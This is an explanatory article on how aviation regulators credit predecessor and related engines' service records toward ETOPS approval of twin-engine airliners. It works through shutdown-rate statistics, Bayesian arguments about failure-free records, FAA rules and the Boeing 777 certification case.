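# Borrowing reliability evidence from predecessor and similar designs

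## Why a new design has too little record of its own

Borrowing reliability evidence means using one design's operating record to help show that another is reliable. The need arises with almost every new product whose failures are rare but serious. For example, a regulator may want to know how often a new engine will stop in flight. The new engine has not run long enough to provide an answer, but an older engine from the same family has run for years. Since the 1980s, aviation regulators have accepted such records as part of the case for a new aircraft. Developers of driverless cars and AI models now reason similarly about new versions of their systems.

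The new product is often a *derivative*, a design made by changing an existing one. The Boeing 777-300ER, for example, is a derivative of the 777-300 with almost 13 feet more wingspan and engines of 115,300 pounds of thrust, according to special conditions that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in the Federal Register (2003). *Credit* is the reduction in the evidence a regulator asks for about the derivative because of its parent's record. This evidence is mostly *service experience*, the hours and failures that accumulate in ordinary use rather than in tests. For aircraft engines, tests have not fully replaced service experience. In the first version of the same special conditions, in 1994, the FAA observed that some problems generally come to light only in revenue service. It added in the 2003 version that establishing a design's true reliability with much confidence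 would take far more data than a flight-test programme yields.

### Twin-engine airliners and the shutdown rate

From 1953, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport unless the FAA authorised otherwise. In 1985 the agency published a procedure for allowing flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180, as the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) recounts. The rules for flights beyond 60 minutes are called ETOPS. The first circular, FAA (1985), measured the 60 minutes in still air at the aircraft's normal cruising speed with one engine out. Since 2007 ETOPS has also covered some flights by aircraft with three or four engines, but the disputes over borrowed evidence mostly concern twins.

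The main reliability measure in ETOPS is the in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate, the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates two engine-hours for every hour in the air. The FAA's definition of a shutdown is broad, as quoted in *in-flight shutdown*, a glossary entry from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC. It includes flameouts, internal failures, icing, swallowed objects, shutdowns by the crew, and even a brief cycling of the start control on an engine that then runs normally for the rest of the flight. It excludes cases where an engine stops and immediately relights automatically.

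For flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, the target is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) explains that this figure is based on a relative risk model, which showed that a 180-minute diversion would be safe at that rate. If one engine stops, the chance at the target rate that the other also stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the two shutdowns have independent causes, the probability of losing both engines on a flight grows with the square of the shutdown rate. It is therefore worth detecting whether an engine type has twice the permitted rate, because that would make a double loss about four times as likely.

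### How much a clean record shows

A *failure rate*, usually written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operation. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* defines it so that λ multiplied by the length of a short interval is approximately the expected number of failures in that interval. *Exposure* is the amount of operation in which a failure could have been seen. It is measured in engine-hours for engines, and may be measured in miles, demands or conversations for other systems.

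If failures occur at random and at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in an exposure t is e^(−λt). An engine type with 0.04 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours has twice the shutdown rate that the 180-minute standard allows. In 15,000 engine-hours, the amount of service Boeing once proposed as sufficient for a new 737, it would average 0.6 shutdowns, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.6), or 55%. In 250,000 engine-hours, the amount the FAA normally expects of a new combination of airframe and engine, it would average ten shutdowns, and the chance of none would be e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

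| True shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of no shutdown in 15,000 engine-hours | Chance of no shutdown in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (limit beyond 180 minutes) | 86% | 8% |
| 0.02 (limit up to 180 minutes) | 74% | 0.7% |
| 0.04 (twice the 180-minute limit) | 55% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 (limit up to 120 minutes) | 47% | 0.0004% |

As the middle column shows, a clean record over 15,000 hours is the most likely result both for a good engine and for one twice as bad, so it does little to distinguish them. For someone who began by thinking the rates 0.02 and 0.04 equally probable, that record raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only 57%.

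A record of no shutdowns in 250,000 hours would be close to decisive, but it is unlikely, because an engine exactly on the standard averages five in that time. The regulator has to look at the observed rate instead, which still depends partly on chance. The engine with a true rate of 0.04 has about a 7% chance of recording five or fewer shutdowns and so appearing to meet the standard.

Ruling out a rate of 0.02 or more per 1,000 engine-hours with the customary 95% confidence takes a clean record of about 150,000 engine-hours. At that rate, the chance of a clean record that long is e^(−3), or roughly 5%. A single engine running day and night would need 17 years to accumulate those hours. A large fleet would get there much sooner, but a large fleet exists only after airlines have bought the aircraft, and they may be reluctant to buy a long-range twin that cannot yet fly the long routes.

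Counting every engine-hour equally, as above, can overstate how much can be learned from a short record, because shutdown rates vary by phase of flight. According to data the FAA cites in the Federal Register, the rate is 6 to 16 times the fleet average during takeoff and 2.5 to 4.5 times during climb. Shutdowns are fewest in cruise, the phase that matters most on an ocean crossing. A fleet on short routes makes more takeoffs per hour than one on long routes, so two records of the same length can represent quite different exposure. The flight-test programme for the original 777, for example, called for 1,000 flights with each engine type, and only 91 in 1,000 lasted two hours or more. A young fleet's record also contains no wear-out failures, because none of its engines is old enough.

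### Where the missing confidence comes from

An assessor who accepts a new design after a short clean record must therefore be relying on something besides that record. Bayesian statistics includes this in the *prior*, the probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before the new design's own data are counted. The *posterior* is the distribution after they are counted.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much a failure-free test can show about reliability. They first considered an observer with no useful prior opinion, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability of getting through a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so a thousand clean hours give only an even chance of another thousand. For the engine example, the same assumption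 gives only a 26% probability that the true shutdown rate is 0.02 or lower after 15,000 clean hours. Littlewood and Strigini concede that such an observer is rather unrealistic, since people who assess a product nearly always know something about where it came from.

So they also looked at an observer who does hold an opinion. Suppose the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failing. They worked out what the observer must have believed before the test to conclude that the requirement is met. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised that to 50%. Other priors that meet the requirement start even closer to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test began.

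Littlewood and Strigini's paper is about software with extreme requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A shutdown target of one in 50,000 hours is far less demanding, and an engine fleet can eventually build its own record. But the problem has the same structure when someone has to decide whether to let the aircraft fly. At that point the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation. The record of an earlier design is an obvious candidate for that foundation.

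### A rate, a list of causes, or trust in the maker

The record of an earlier design can include several kinds of evidence, which do not all carry over to a new design on the same terms. Boeing's case for the 737 Next Generation had three parts, according to the Federal Register. The aircraft was derived from earlier 737s with an exceptional reliability record, its designers had applied lessons from other ETOPS programmes, and Boeing had shown with the 777 that it could manage problems as they appeared in service. Boeing was borrowing, respectively, a failure rate, a list of known failure causes, and confidence in its own methods.

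An assessor can borrow a failure rate by counting the old design's hours and failures, in whole or in part, as though the new design had produced them. This is the most powerful evidence to borrow because it goes straight into the calculation, but it also needs the strongest assumption, which is that the new design fails at the same rate as the old one, or at a rate that differs by a known amount, and that operators will use it in a similar way. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two sources of error. The first is sampling error, which arises because the old record is only a sample of what the old population would do. The second is the possibility that the new product does not belong to that population because it has some important feature that nobody has seen before. More data on the old design reduces the first error but cannot reduce the second.

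Even if a new design differs only slightly from its predecessor, the predecessor's record may not apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can weaken the whole by shifting strain to another part that was not designed to bear it.

Suppose a predecessor engine had 10 shutdowns in a million engine-hours, a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, and its derivative has three shutdowns in its first 15,000 hours. The derivative's own rate is 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the 180-minute limit. Combining the two records without discounting the older one gives a rate of 0.013, which is well within the limit and hides the derivative's high rate. The usual remedy is to count only a fraction of the old hours, but the result then depends heavily on the fraction chosen.

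The maker can list the causes of every failure on earlier designs and show that each is absent from the new one. The FAA required this of applicants seeking ETOPS approval without prior service. This method does not apply any figure from the old design to the new one, so the two need not fail at similar rates, and the list is useful even when the designs differ a good deal. The FAA also used past failures to choose test conditions, such as high engine vibration, or repeated soaking in humid weather on the ground followed by long flights in extreme cold.

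Borrowing evidence from predecessors assumes that the corrections to their faults work, that these corrections introduce no new faults, and that the new design has few ways of failing that the earlier designs lacked. The last assumption is the weakest, because a list of past causes of failure does not include new ones. In 2003 the FAA judged that design lessons and additional tests do not assure the level of reliability that service experience would have established, only an acceptable starting point for managing the fleet.

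A company whose last several products turned out well may expect some trust in its methods for the next one. This assumes that the new project will follow the same process, with comparable people, tools and difficulty. Even if it does, the past successes support less confidence than they seem to. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial of the method with the same unknown chance of success. If nothing is known about that chance beforehand, n successes in n projects give an expected probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project succeeds. Three successes out of three give 80%, ten out of ten give 92%, and reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row. Few makers of aircraft or of anything comparably complex have completed 98 similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula, if anything, overestimates the chance of success, because real projects resemble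 one another less than it assumes.

Trust in a maker can also be trust that it will find and fix faults quickly after the aircraft enters service, as in the argument from the 777. A maker can do this even if the design has many faults. Such trust therefore supports letting the aircraft fly under close watch, but it is poor evidence that the failure rate will be low on the first day.

Before an old record can count for a new design, someone must show how alike the two are, and it matters who has to do so. The shortage of service data that makes borrowing attractive also makes differences between the designs hard to detect. If 15,000 clean hours cannot distinguish an engine that just meets the standard from one that is twice as bad, they also cannot reveal that a derivative is twice as bad as its parent. A sceptic who had to prove the difference from early service data would usually fail, even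 if the difference was real. The current US rule, *Appendix K* to the FAA's airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, requires the applicant to identify the experience on another aircraft that should count and persuade the FAA to accept it.

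## Counting the hours of related engines and airframes in the first ETOPS approvals

The option of counting another aircraft's hours dates from the first ETOPS circular, AC 120-42, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), which covered flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. Some twins were already flying slightly beyond 60 minutes in the Caribbean, where the FAA had allowed flights up to 75 minutes from an airport since the 1970s, after evaluating the area, the aircraft and the operators. By 1985 some new twins could match the range and payload of many older aircraft with three or four engines, and the industry wanted to use them on long routes.

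The FAA first approved an aircraft type with a particular engine, then approved each airline that wanted to fly that combination on long routes. Evidence from a related engine could help with both approvals, but in the second it mainly helped show that the airline was competent.

### The record the FAA wanted to see

The FAA's main numerical requirement for the aircraft limited the probability of losing both engines from independent causes. The limit was 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million, counting all causes, and 10⁻⁹ per hour counting only causes in the design.

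These figures imply engine shutdown rates. If each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that either of the two shuts down is about 2λ per hour, and the other engine then has a chance of about λD of shutting down during a diversion of D hours. Both engines therefore fail about 2λ²D times per hour of flight. For a two-hour diversion, that equals 10⁻⁸ when λ is 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, the limit US rules now set for 120-minute approval. The stricter figure for design causes gives a λ of about 0.016 per 1,000 engine-hours.

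In an engine that only just met both requirements, the design would cause about a third of the shutdowns, and other factors, such as maintenance errors, would cause the rest. An engine keeps its design faults when it is fitted to a different aircraft, but maintenance errors depend more on the airlines that fly it, so a record from elsewhere predicts them less well.

FAA specialists judged the shutdown rate from the *world fleet*, meaning every airline's aircraft with that combination of airframe and engine. They examined each significant failure, along with 6- and 12-month averages that would show a worsening trend. When they estimated the chance of losing both engines, they could adjust the second engine's shutdown rate to allow for scarce or variable data, so a short record could count against an applicant.

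### Compensating factors

According to the Federal Aviation Administration, an assessment normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in the world fleet to produce meaningful results. A twin-engine airplane that flies ten hours a day accumulates 7,300 engine-hours a year, so a fleet of 34 would take about a year to reach that total.

The FAA would accept fewer hours if "compensating factors" provided a "reasonable equivalent data base". Its two examples were a wide distribution of the hours across the fleet and experience with "the same engine model on a different airplane installation", if that experience was "extensive and appropriate". It gave no formula for converting hours on the other aircraft into hours on the new one, and relied on engineering judgement with statistics as an aid.

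The example of the other aircraft covers only a single engine model on two airframes. Elsewhere in the circular, the FAA lists what its specialists should consider when they examine past failures, including whether the engine is new or a derivative of an existing model. That could affect how the specialists interpreted a failure, but the FAA did not name it as a reason to reduce the hours. A manufacturer could still argue for credit from an earlier model, since the FAA gave the two compensating factors only as examples.

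The FAA applied a looser standard to airlines. It normally wanted an airline to have flown the airframe-engine combination for 12 consecutive months, but would consider less if the airline had extensive experience with "a related power unit on another airplane" that had proved reliable. A related engine was enough because the FAA was judging whether the airline could keep the new engine reliable, and mechanics who know a similar engine bring useful skills even if the two fail at different rates. The FAA could also ask for more than 12 months if the aircraft had not yet reached heavy maintenance or had made unusually few takeoffs.

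An airline could also qualify for a longer diversion limit based partly on its own record. The 1985 circular let airlines that met several extra conditions exceed the 120-minute limit by up to 15%, to 138 minutes. One condition was an engine shutdown rate significantly below the world average for the airframe-engine combination. A small airline would have found this hard to prove. Five twins each flying ten hours a day accumulate 36,500 engine-hours in a year, and even at an average rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, they would have a 48% chance of no shutdowns. The FAA dropped the extension in 1988 and restored the 138-minute limit in 1994.

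### From the CF6-80A to the CF6-80C2

An assessor has to assume more about a derivative engine than about an unchanged engine on a new aircraft. General Electric's CF6-80C2, for example, followed the CF6-80A with a larger fan and an extra stage in the low-pressure turbine. The fan is the rotor at the front that produces most of the thrust, and the low-pressure turbine near the back drives it through a shaft. A larger fan generally takes more power to turn, and the extra stage helps supply it.

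Suppose, with invented figures, that the older engine has a well-established rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and that half of those shutdowns begin in parts the new engine keeps. If these parts fail as often as before, they contribute 0.01 to the new engine's rate. Everything that changed can then contribute at most 0.01 if the new engine is to stay within the 180-minute limit of 0.02.

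Ruling out a higher contribution with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 engine-hours without a shutdown caused by the changed parts. An assessor who ignored the old engine could rule out a rate above 0.02 for the whole new engine after 150,000 hours without a shutdown. Credit for the unchanged parts has not shortened the wait, because it leaves a smaller rate to demonstrate, which takes longer.

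To save time, the manufacturer must also claim that the new fan and turbine will fail about as rarely as the old ones. The old engine's hours cannot establish this by themselves, because that engine did not have the new parts. The manufacturer must support the claim with design analysis, tests and its success with similar changes. Even the assumption about the unchanged parts is open to doubt, because a larger fan and a longer turbine can change the loads on the shaft and bearings, much as in Littlewood and Strigini's example of the reinforced structure.

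Moving the finished CF6-80C2 from one aircraft to another is a smaller step. The fan, turbines and shafts stay the same, so hours on the first aircraft are direct evidence of their reliability. But the FAA approves a combination of airframe and engine, and its definition of the propulsion system covers every component necessary for propulsion, including parts that the engine maker does not supply. A fault in the new aircraft's fuel supply could stop an otherwise reliable engine, and it would not have shown up during the hours on the first aircraft. Airlines may also fly one aircraft with more takeoffs per hour than the other.

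The CF6-80C2 and Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 both powered Airbus and Boeing twins. Their makers could therefore seek the kind of credit the FAA had named in 1985 for one engine model used on two aircraft, without relying on an earlier engine's record.

### The first approvals

The Boeing 767-200ER was the first twin-engine aircraft approved under the new guidelines, according to *Extended Range Operation of Twin-Engine Commercial Airplanes*. Even an approval based entirely on an aircraft's own hours involved some borrowing because, according to the Federal Register (2003), the FAA normally used an aircraft's service experience on ordinary routes to judge whether it was suitable for long ones.

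The second circular, AC 120-42A, added a 180-minute stage in December 1988. An aircraft normally qualified for 120 minutes after 250,000 engine-hours of reliable service in the world fleet, and for 180 minutes after at least a year of reliable operation at 120. The FAA could still accept fewer hours where compensating factors gave a reasonably equivalent database.

A year of 120-minute operations is good evidence about the engines, because an engine's chance of stopping in cruise hardly depends on the distance to the nearest airport. It is weaker evidence about equipment that crews need only during a diversion. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration required cargo-fire protection to last through the most critical diversion, plus 15 minutes of holding, an approach and a landing. A year without a cargo fire cannot show that the extinguishing system would last an extra hour, and the FAA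 asked for analysis or tests to establish that.

The later approvals included other Boeing and Airbus twins and newer engines. In its 2003 proposal for permanent ETOPS rules, the FAA reported that aircraft with new engines and aircraft with derivative engines had both demonstrated the required reliability in service under normal procedures. So at least some derivatives had to build their own service record, though not necessarily by flying 250,000 hours first, because the normal procedures included the compensating factors.

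The 1985 circular called for a published reliability report on each airframe-engine combination. In the report, the FAA had to declare whether the engines were reliable enough and specify the configuration, maintenance and operating limits it recommended. It did not have to state how many hours it had credited from another aircraft. For the 757, the 767, the A310 and the A300-600, approval alone therefore does not show how much of the record, if any, was borrowed.

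Manufacturers also corrected faults as the hours accumulated, so the engine the FAA approved could differ from the one that had produced much of the record. The FAA therefore checked the corrections. It would conclude that the engine could achieve acceptable reliability if every significant deficiency had an approved remedy that the manufacturer had incorporated and verified.

The current rule for 120-minute approval still uses this reasoning. An engine with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 per 1,000 hours can qualify if the applicant lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Approval then depends on both the engine's record and a forecast of how well those actions will work. Suppose a fleet has 12 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, a rate of 0.048, and one fault caused eight of them. If the remedy prevents all eight, the remaining four give a rate of 0.016. If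 it prevents only six, six shutdowns remain and the rate is 0.024, which is too high.

### A significant portion

For its first two decades, ETOPS had no regulation of its own. The FAA granted each airline a deviation from the 60-minute rule, using the circulars as guidance. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Air Carrier Operations Issues* (2000) assigned a working group to turn this practice into regulations. In its 2002 report, the group argued that deviations were not meant to replace rulemaking in the long term. The FAA issued the final rule in January 2007.

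Paragraph K25.2.1(a) of Appendix K, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, keeps the minimum of 250,000 engine-hours and lets the FAA accept fewer if the applicant identifies acceptable compensating factors. Hours flown on a different aircraft can be one such factor, but the candidate aircraft itself must still supply "a significant portion of the total service experience". The wording was still in force in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations.

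This clause no longer mentions the same engine model, as the 1985 example did, so it leaves more room to argue for counting a related engine's hours. It also limits borrowing, which the 1985 example did not. However, it does not define "significant" or specify whether the portion is of the required hours or of all the hours accumulated. Suppose a new aircraft has 100,000 engine-hours and its predecessor has two million. The new aircraft supplies 40% of the required 250,000 hours, but less than 5% of the combined total. The parallel clause for aircraft with three or four engines refers to the "total required service experience", which suggests that 40% is the relevant figure, but the clause for twins omits the word "required".

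European regulators took part in the American working group so that the two sets of standards would agree. Europe's guidance is AMC 20-6, part of *General Acceptable Means of Compliance for Airworthiness of Products, Parts and Appliances*, published by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. AMC 20-6 covers both certification and operation, whereas the FAA has Appendix K for the aircraft and a separate circular for airlines.

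In Appendix K, borrowed experience reduces the hours an applicant must accumulate, but it does not count toward the shutdown rate. Paragraph K25.2.1(b) requires the combination's own world fleet to meet the shutdown-rate limit, as a 12-month rolling average, unless the FAA approves otherwise. A manufacturer therefore cannot offset a poor start with a predecessor's good record. In the previous section's example, the derivative with three shutdowns in 15,000 hours would fail this test no matter how many hours its parent had flown without a shutdown.

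However, this test becomes less reliable as an applicant borrows more hours. The table below shows how often the test would give the wrong answer by chance at the 180-minute limit of 0.02, assuming for simplicity that the fleet flew all its hours within the 12 months.

| Candidate's own engine-hours | Most shutdowns it can have and still pass | Chance that an engine with a true rate of 0.04 passes | Chance that an engine with a true rate of 0.01 fails |
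|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 5 | 7% | 4% |
| 125,000 | 2 | 12% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 41% | 9% |
| 15,000 | 0 | 55% | 14% |

An engine with twice the permitted rate would pass about two times in five on 50,000 hours of its own. The other aircraft's record has to make up for this weakness. Suppose an assessor thinks the true rate is either 0.01 or 0.04, and the other aircraft's record justifies 90% confidence in the lower rate. If the candidate then passes on 50,000 hours of its own, the probability that it has the higher rate falls from 10% to about 5%. An assessor who had no related record and began at 50% would need the candidate to pass on the full 250,000 hours to reach about 7%. In this example, the smaller record is a reasonable equivalent of the larger one.

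The equivalence holds only if 90% is the right starting point. If the two aircraft differ in some way that makes the old record irrelevant, the assessor should have started at 50%, and a pass on 50,000 hours leaves a 31% chance that the engine is bad. Requiring a significant portion of the hours from the candidate limits the damage from such a mistake. It also means that the new combination has flown long enough to give a chance of finding installation faults that experience on the other aircraft could not reveal.

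An applicant who wants to rely on very little service experience must use another method and supply other evidence. Appendix K accepts 15,000 engine-hours, 6% of the usual minimum, only if the applicant also meets most of the design and test requirements that grew out of the Boeing 777 programme.

An applicant may choose whether to claim credit for good experience on another aircraft. But if it relies on service experience, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to assess the other important systems on its own aircraft too, and to include relevant problems with similar or identical equipment on other types of aircraft, as far as the information is reasonably available.

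## Using earlier failures instead of earlier hours

A manufacturer that wants ETOPS approval before its aircraft enters service has no service hours for that aircraft. It can instead show that the new design avoids the cause of each failure in its earlier aircraft. This was central to Boeing's case for the 777. The FAA approved the first version, with Pratt & Whitney PW4077 engines, on 30 May 1995, and the aircraft entered service in June, according to the Federal Register.

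Boeing had applied in June 1990 for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, and proposed that it include ETOPS approval for 180 minutes. No procedure existed for this, because ETOPS approval normally depended on service experience. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) supplied one. Special conditions are extra safety standards for a design feature that existing rules do not cover, which in this case was the early approval itself.

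Two of the seven commenters on the proposal opposed it. One wanted the FAA to grant only 120 minutes at first, and 180 minutes after 20,000 engine-hours for derivative engines or 50,000 for new technology. Even 20,000 hours would have provided little more evidence about the shutdown rate than the 15,000 in the earlier example. The FAA replied that design for reliability, lessons learned, tests, demonstrated reliability and problem tracking would together make up for the missing service experience, though none would be enough alone.

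Another commenter argued that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever reached stable 180-minute reliability at entry into service, and that only products very similar to earlier ones had done so. The FAA responded with the example of the Airbus A320 and its CFM56-5 engines. Four months after the A320 entered service, its shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the 180-minute limit, and the rate took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the aircraft had only two shutdowns in its first two years. The early rate was high because the fleet had flown so little. A single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours gives a rate of 0.14.

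The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable from the start. Its explanation of the early figure is plausible, since an engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the limit has a 13% chance of at least one shutdown in 7,000 hours. But 7,000 hours are too few to show that the engine was already reliable then, and the later record could also reflect corrections made in the meantime.

### Removing known causes

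Earlier certification rules required an aircraft to fly and land safely after any single propulsion failure. Because a shutdown had to be survivable, preventing shutdowns had not been a major design goal. For the 777, the FAA's design-for-reliability requirement was that Boeing design the propulsion system to prevent failures that could stop an engine in flight. The FAA expected this to have a large effect, because engineers would have to consider the risk of a shutdown in ordinary design decisions.

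The lessons-learned element was based on a *relevant experience assessment*. For each system covered, Boeing had to assess the design, manufacturing and operational problems on its earlier aircraft. The assessment also had to include the record of systems bought from suppliers and, as far as possible, of components on other manufacturers' aircraft. Boeing then had to identify what it had done to prevent each problem on the 777 and define tests to show that the corrections worked.

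For example, if mechanics had mixed up two similar electrical connectors on an earlier aircraft, Boeing could design the 777's connectors to fit only the right sockets. Removing a troublesome component could also count as a correction if that prevented similar problems.

An hour without a shutdown is evidence against every possible cause of shutdown, including causes nobody has thought of, while a corrected fault is evidence about only one. However, a corrected fault stays useful as evidence even when the designs differ a good deal.

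The FAA's reasoning was that eliminating known causes would leave some margin for unforeseen ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older engine had λ = 0.03 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Known causes account for a fraction f of them, the corrections prevent a fraction e of those, and the new design adds causes of its own at a rate n. If everything else stays the same, the new engine's rate is

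λ(1 − fe) + n.

With f = 0.8 and e = 0.9, the old causes contribute 0.0084, which leaves 0.0116 for new causes within the 180-minute limit of 0.02. One badly designed part could use up all of that margin. The older engine's failures help estimate the first term but provide no direct evidence about n. Even the first term assumes that the uncorrected causes will be as frequent in the new engine as in the old one, and borrowing a failure rate requires the same kind of assumption.

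The FAA did not try to estimate these quantities. When one commenter asked it to include a shutdown-rate target in the special conditions, it declined because the test programme would be too small to support a confident calculation. It did not use an earlier engine's rate instead.

This approach also let the FAA avoid deciding how similar an engine had to be to its predecessor. The FAA reported that the industry had discussed giving derivative engines credit for past service but had never agreed on how to distinguish them from new ones. It argued that every engine since the first turbines was in a sense a derivative, so the special conditions applied equally to all.

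The list's usefulness still depended on how similar the designs were. One commenter warned that lessons learned become less effective once a new product differs enough from the old one, and wanted Boeing to show that its past experience applied. The FAA agreed that experience could lose its relevance but thought the assessment already dealt with this. It also argued that general lessons, such as designing connectors that mechanics cannot swap, apply even to new technology. They do, but engineers cannot use them to predict how a new material or mechanism will fail.

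### Looking for new causes

The tests had to check the corrections and find faults that were not on the list. One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 cycles on the ground, each representing a flight from engine start to shutdown. A complete aircraft then had to make 1,000 flights with each engine type. The FAA chose these tests partly because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on aircraft evaluated for ETOPS had appeared within 3,000 cycles. It concluded that the tests would reveal nearly all potential causes of shutdowns.

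That conclusion does not follow from the 99% figure alone, because the figure describes whole fleets. Suppose a fault stops one engine in 100 during its first 3,000 cycles. A fleet of 300 engines would have about three shutdowns, but a single test engine under the same conditions would have only a 1% chance of stopping. To have a better chance of detecting the fault, engineers have to make the test harsher than ordinary service or find the damage before it stops the engine.

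For demonstrated reliability, the FAA required the type and frequency of failures during the 777's flight testing to be consistent with those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. The FAA acknowledged that this comparison would not measure the 777's reliability statistically, but argued that programmes with more design problems during certification had generally had more problems in service.

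The flights themselves added little evidence about the shutdown rate. Even if they had averaged two hours, they would have produced only 4,000 engine-hours. An engine with twice the permitted shutdown rate would have an 85% chance of no shutdowns in that time.

Problem tracking covered what the other elements missed. Before approval, Boeing had to correct any safety problems found in development, and afterwards it had to report any that appeared. According to the Federal Register, the reporting system had to continue for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service. Over the same period, one engine of each type had to be run more than the most heavily used engines in the fleet, so that engineers could find cyclic wear before it affected passengers.

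The FAA had, in effect, moved its usual observation period from before approval to after it. The aircraft could fly long routes while the evidence accumulated, and the FAA could order corrections or withdraw the approval if serious faults appeared.

### Results in service

In 2003 the FAA reviewed how the 777 had performed. According to the Federal Register, none of its three engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least its first year in service. Shutdown rates then rose to the peaks below.

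| Engine type | ETOPS approval | Peak 12-month average, shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Month of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | May 1995 | 0.018 | October 1996 |
| General Electric GE90 | October 1996 | 0.021 | July 1998 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | October 1996 | 0.016 | December 1997 |

The FAA described all three rates as within the 180-minute limit of 0.02, although the GE90 exceeded it slightly for one month. These are good results, especially since a peak is the worst point in a record, but they rest on few events. The Pratt & Whitney peak followed two shutdowns, which implies about 111,000 engine-hours in the preceding 12 months. An engine with a true rate of 0.04 would have about an 18% chance of two or fewer shutdowns in that many hours.

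The FAA also found significant design problems on all three engine types after approving them. During the first two years after each approval, it worried that the early process had failed to identify these faults. Its review lists 24 problem reports, eight of them labelled in-flight shutdowns. The others include oil leaks, engine surges and diversions, and some involved faults that could have stopped an engine in different circumstances. The FAA noted that the shutdown rates would have been significantly higher if every event had ended in a shutdown.

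At least four of the eight shutdowns involved a familiar kind of cause, mistakes in maintenance or assembly. The Federal Register attributes the first Pratt & Whitney shutdown to a plastic shipping cap left in an oil line during a fleet upgrade, and describes the second as a repeat of that problem. An earlier report had linked what appears to be the same line to a diversion for low oil. If it was the same line, the cap was left there during work to correct the earlier problem.

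Engineers needed time to correct even the faults they knew about. On 22 June 1998 a GE90 lost oil because the threaded inserts that held its oil filter cover had pulled out. A month later another GE90 had to be shut down because over-tightened bolts had stripped the threads in the same kind of insert. Between those two events, a main bearing failed in a third GE90 during cruise.

The test engines had shown early signs of some of these failures without failing themselves. After the 3,000-cycle ground tests, all three engine makers dismantled their engines and recorded the condition of the parts. Some of the conditions they recorded later led to shutdowns or diversions in service, but engineers had classified them as minor deviations from normal, and nobody was required to investigate how they might develop. The FAA's 2003 review concluded that a more thorough inspection could have found most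 of the early failure modes.

It is hard to tell how much the list of earlier failures contributed to the 777's low shutdown rates. There was no comparable 777 designed without the list, and a count of failures in service does not include those the list prevented. The FAA gave much of the credit to how it and the manufacturers managed problems after approval. The 777 fleet was also relatively small, so its engineers had more time to make corrections than those working on the faster-growing 737 Next Generation.

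The FAA had several years of 777 service to consider when, in January 2000, its *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) set conditions for a limited authorisation of up to 207 minutes.

### Tests inherited by more powerful engines

The three engine makers later produced higher-thrust versions for the 777. In 1994 a commenter had asked what the FAA would require of such variants. The FAA declined to define the requirements in advance, saying the tests would depend on how much the new version had in common with the approved one and how much credit for service experience it deserved.

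The FAA accepted the original engines' 3,000-cycle and 1,000-flight tests as showing compliance for the higher-thrust versions because the hardware was similar. Boeing and the engine makers ran smaller ground and flight tests aimed at the changes.

The new versions therefore relied on earlier test results, which the special conditions had not allowed for the first 777 engines. This is reasonable if the unchanged parts behave as they did before, but the Federal Register refers to failure modes whose risk increases with thrust. Its review of the 1,000-flight tests leaves out the higher-thrust versions and gives no separate shutdown rates for them, so it does not show how well reusing the results worked.

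The 777-300ER was a larger step. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Boeing 777* lists the engines of the earlier long-range 777-200ER at 90,000 pounds of thrust, and those of the 777-300ER were 28% more powerful. Boeing asked the FAA to adapt the special conditions to what the original 777 programmes had shown, and the FAA amended them in October 2003.

The amended conditions kept the 3,000-cycle engine test and added a full teardown. Engineers had to analyse any abnormal condition they found and consider whether it could cause a shutdown in service. The engine also had to run in a complete nacelle, the housing that surrounds it on the wing. Boeing had wanted to delete "complete", but the FAA feared that an applicant might then leave out something important, such as a working thrust reverser.

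Boeing no longer had to make 1,000 flights. It had to demonstrate long flights between varied airports, maximum-length diversions on one engine, and repeated exposure to humid weather before long, cold cruises. It could share the work among several aircraft and planned to use three, which would reveal more of the variation between aircraft.

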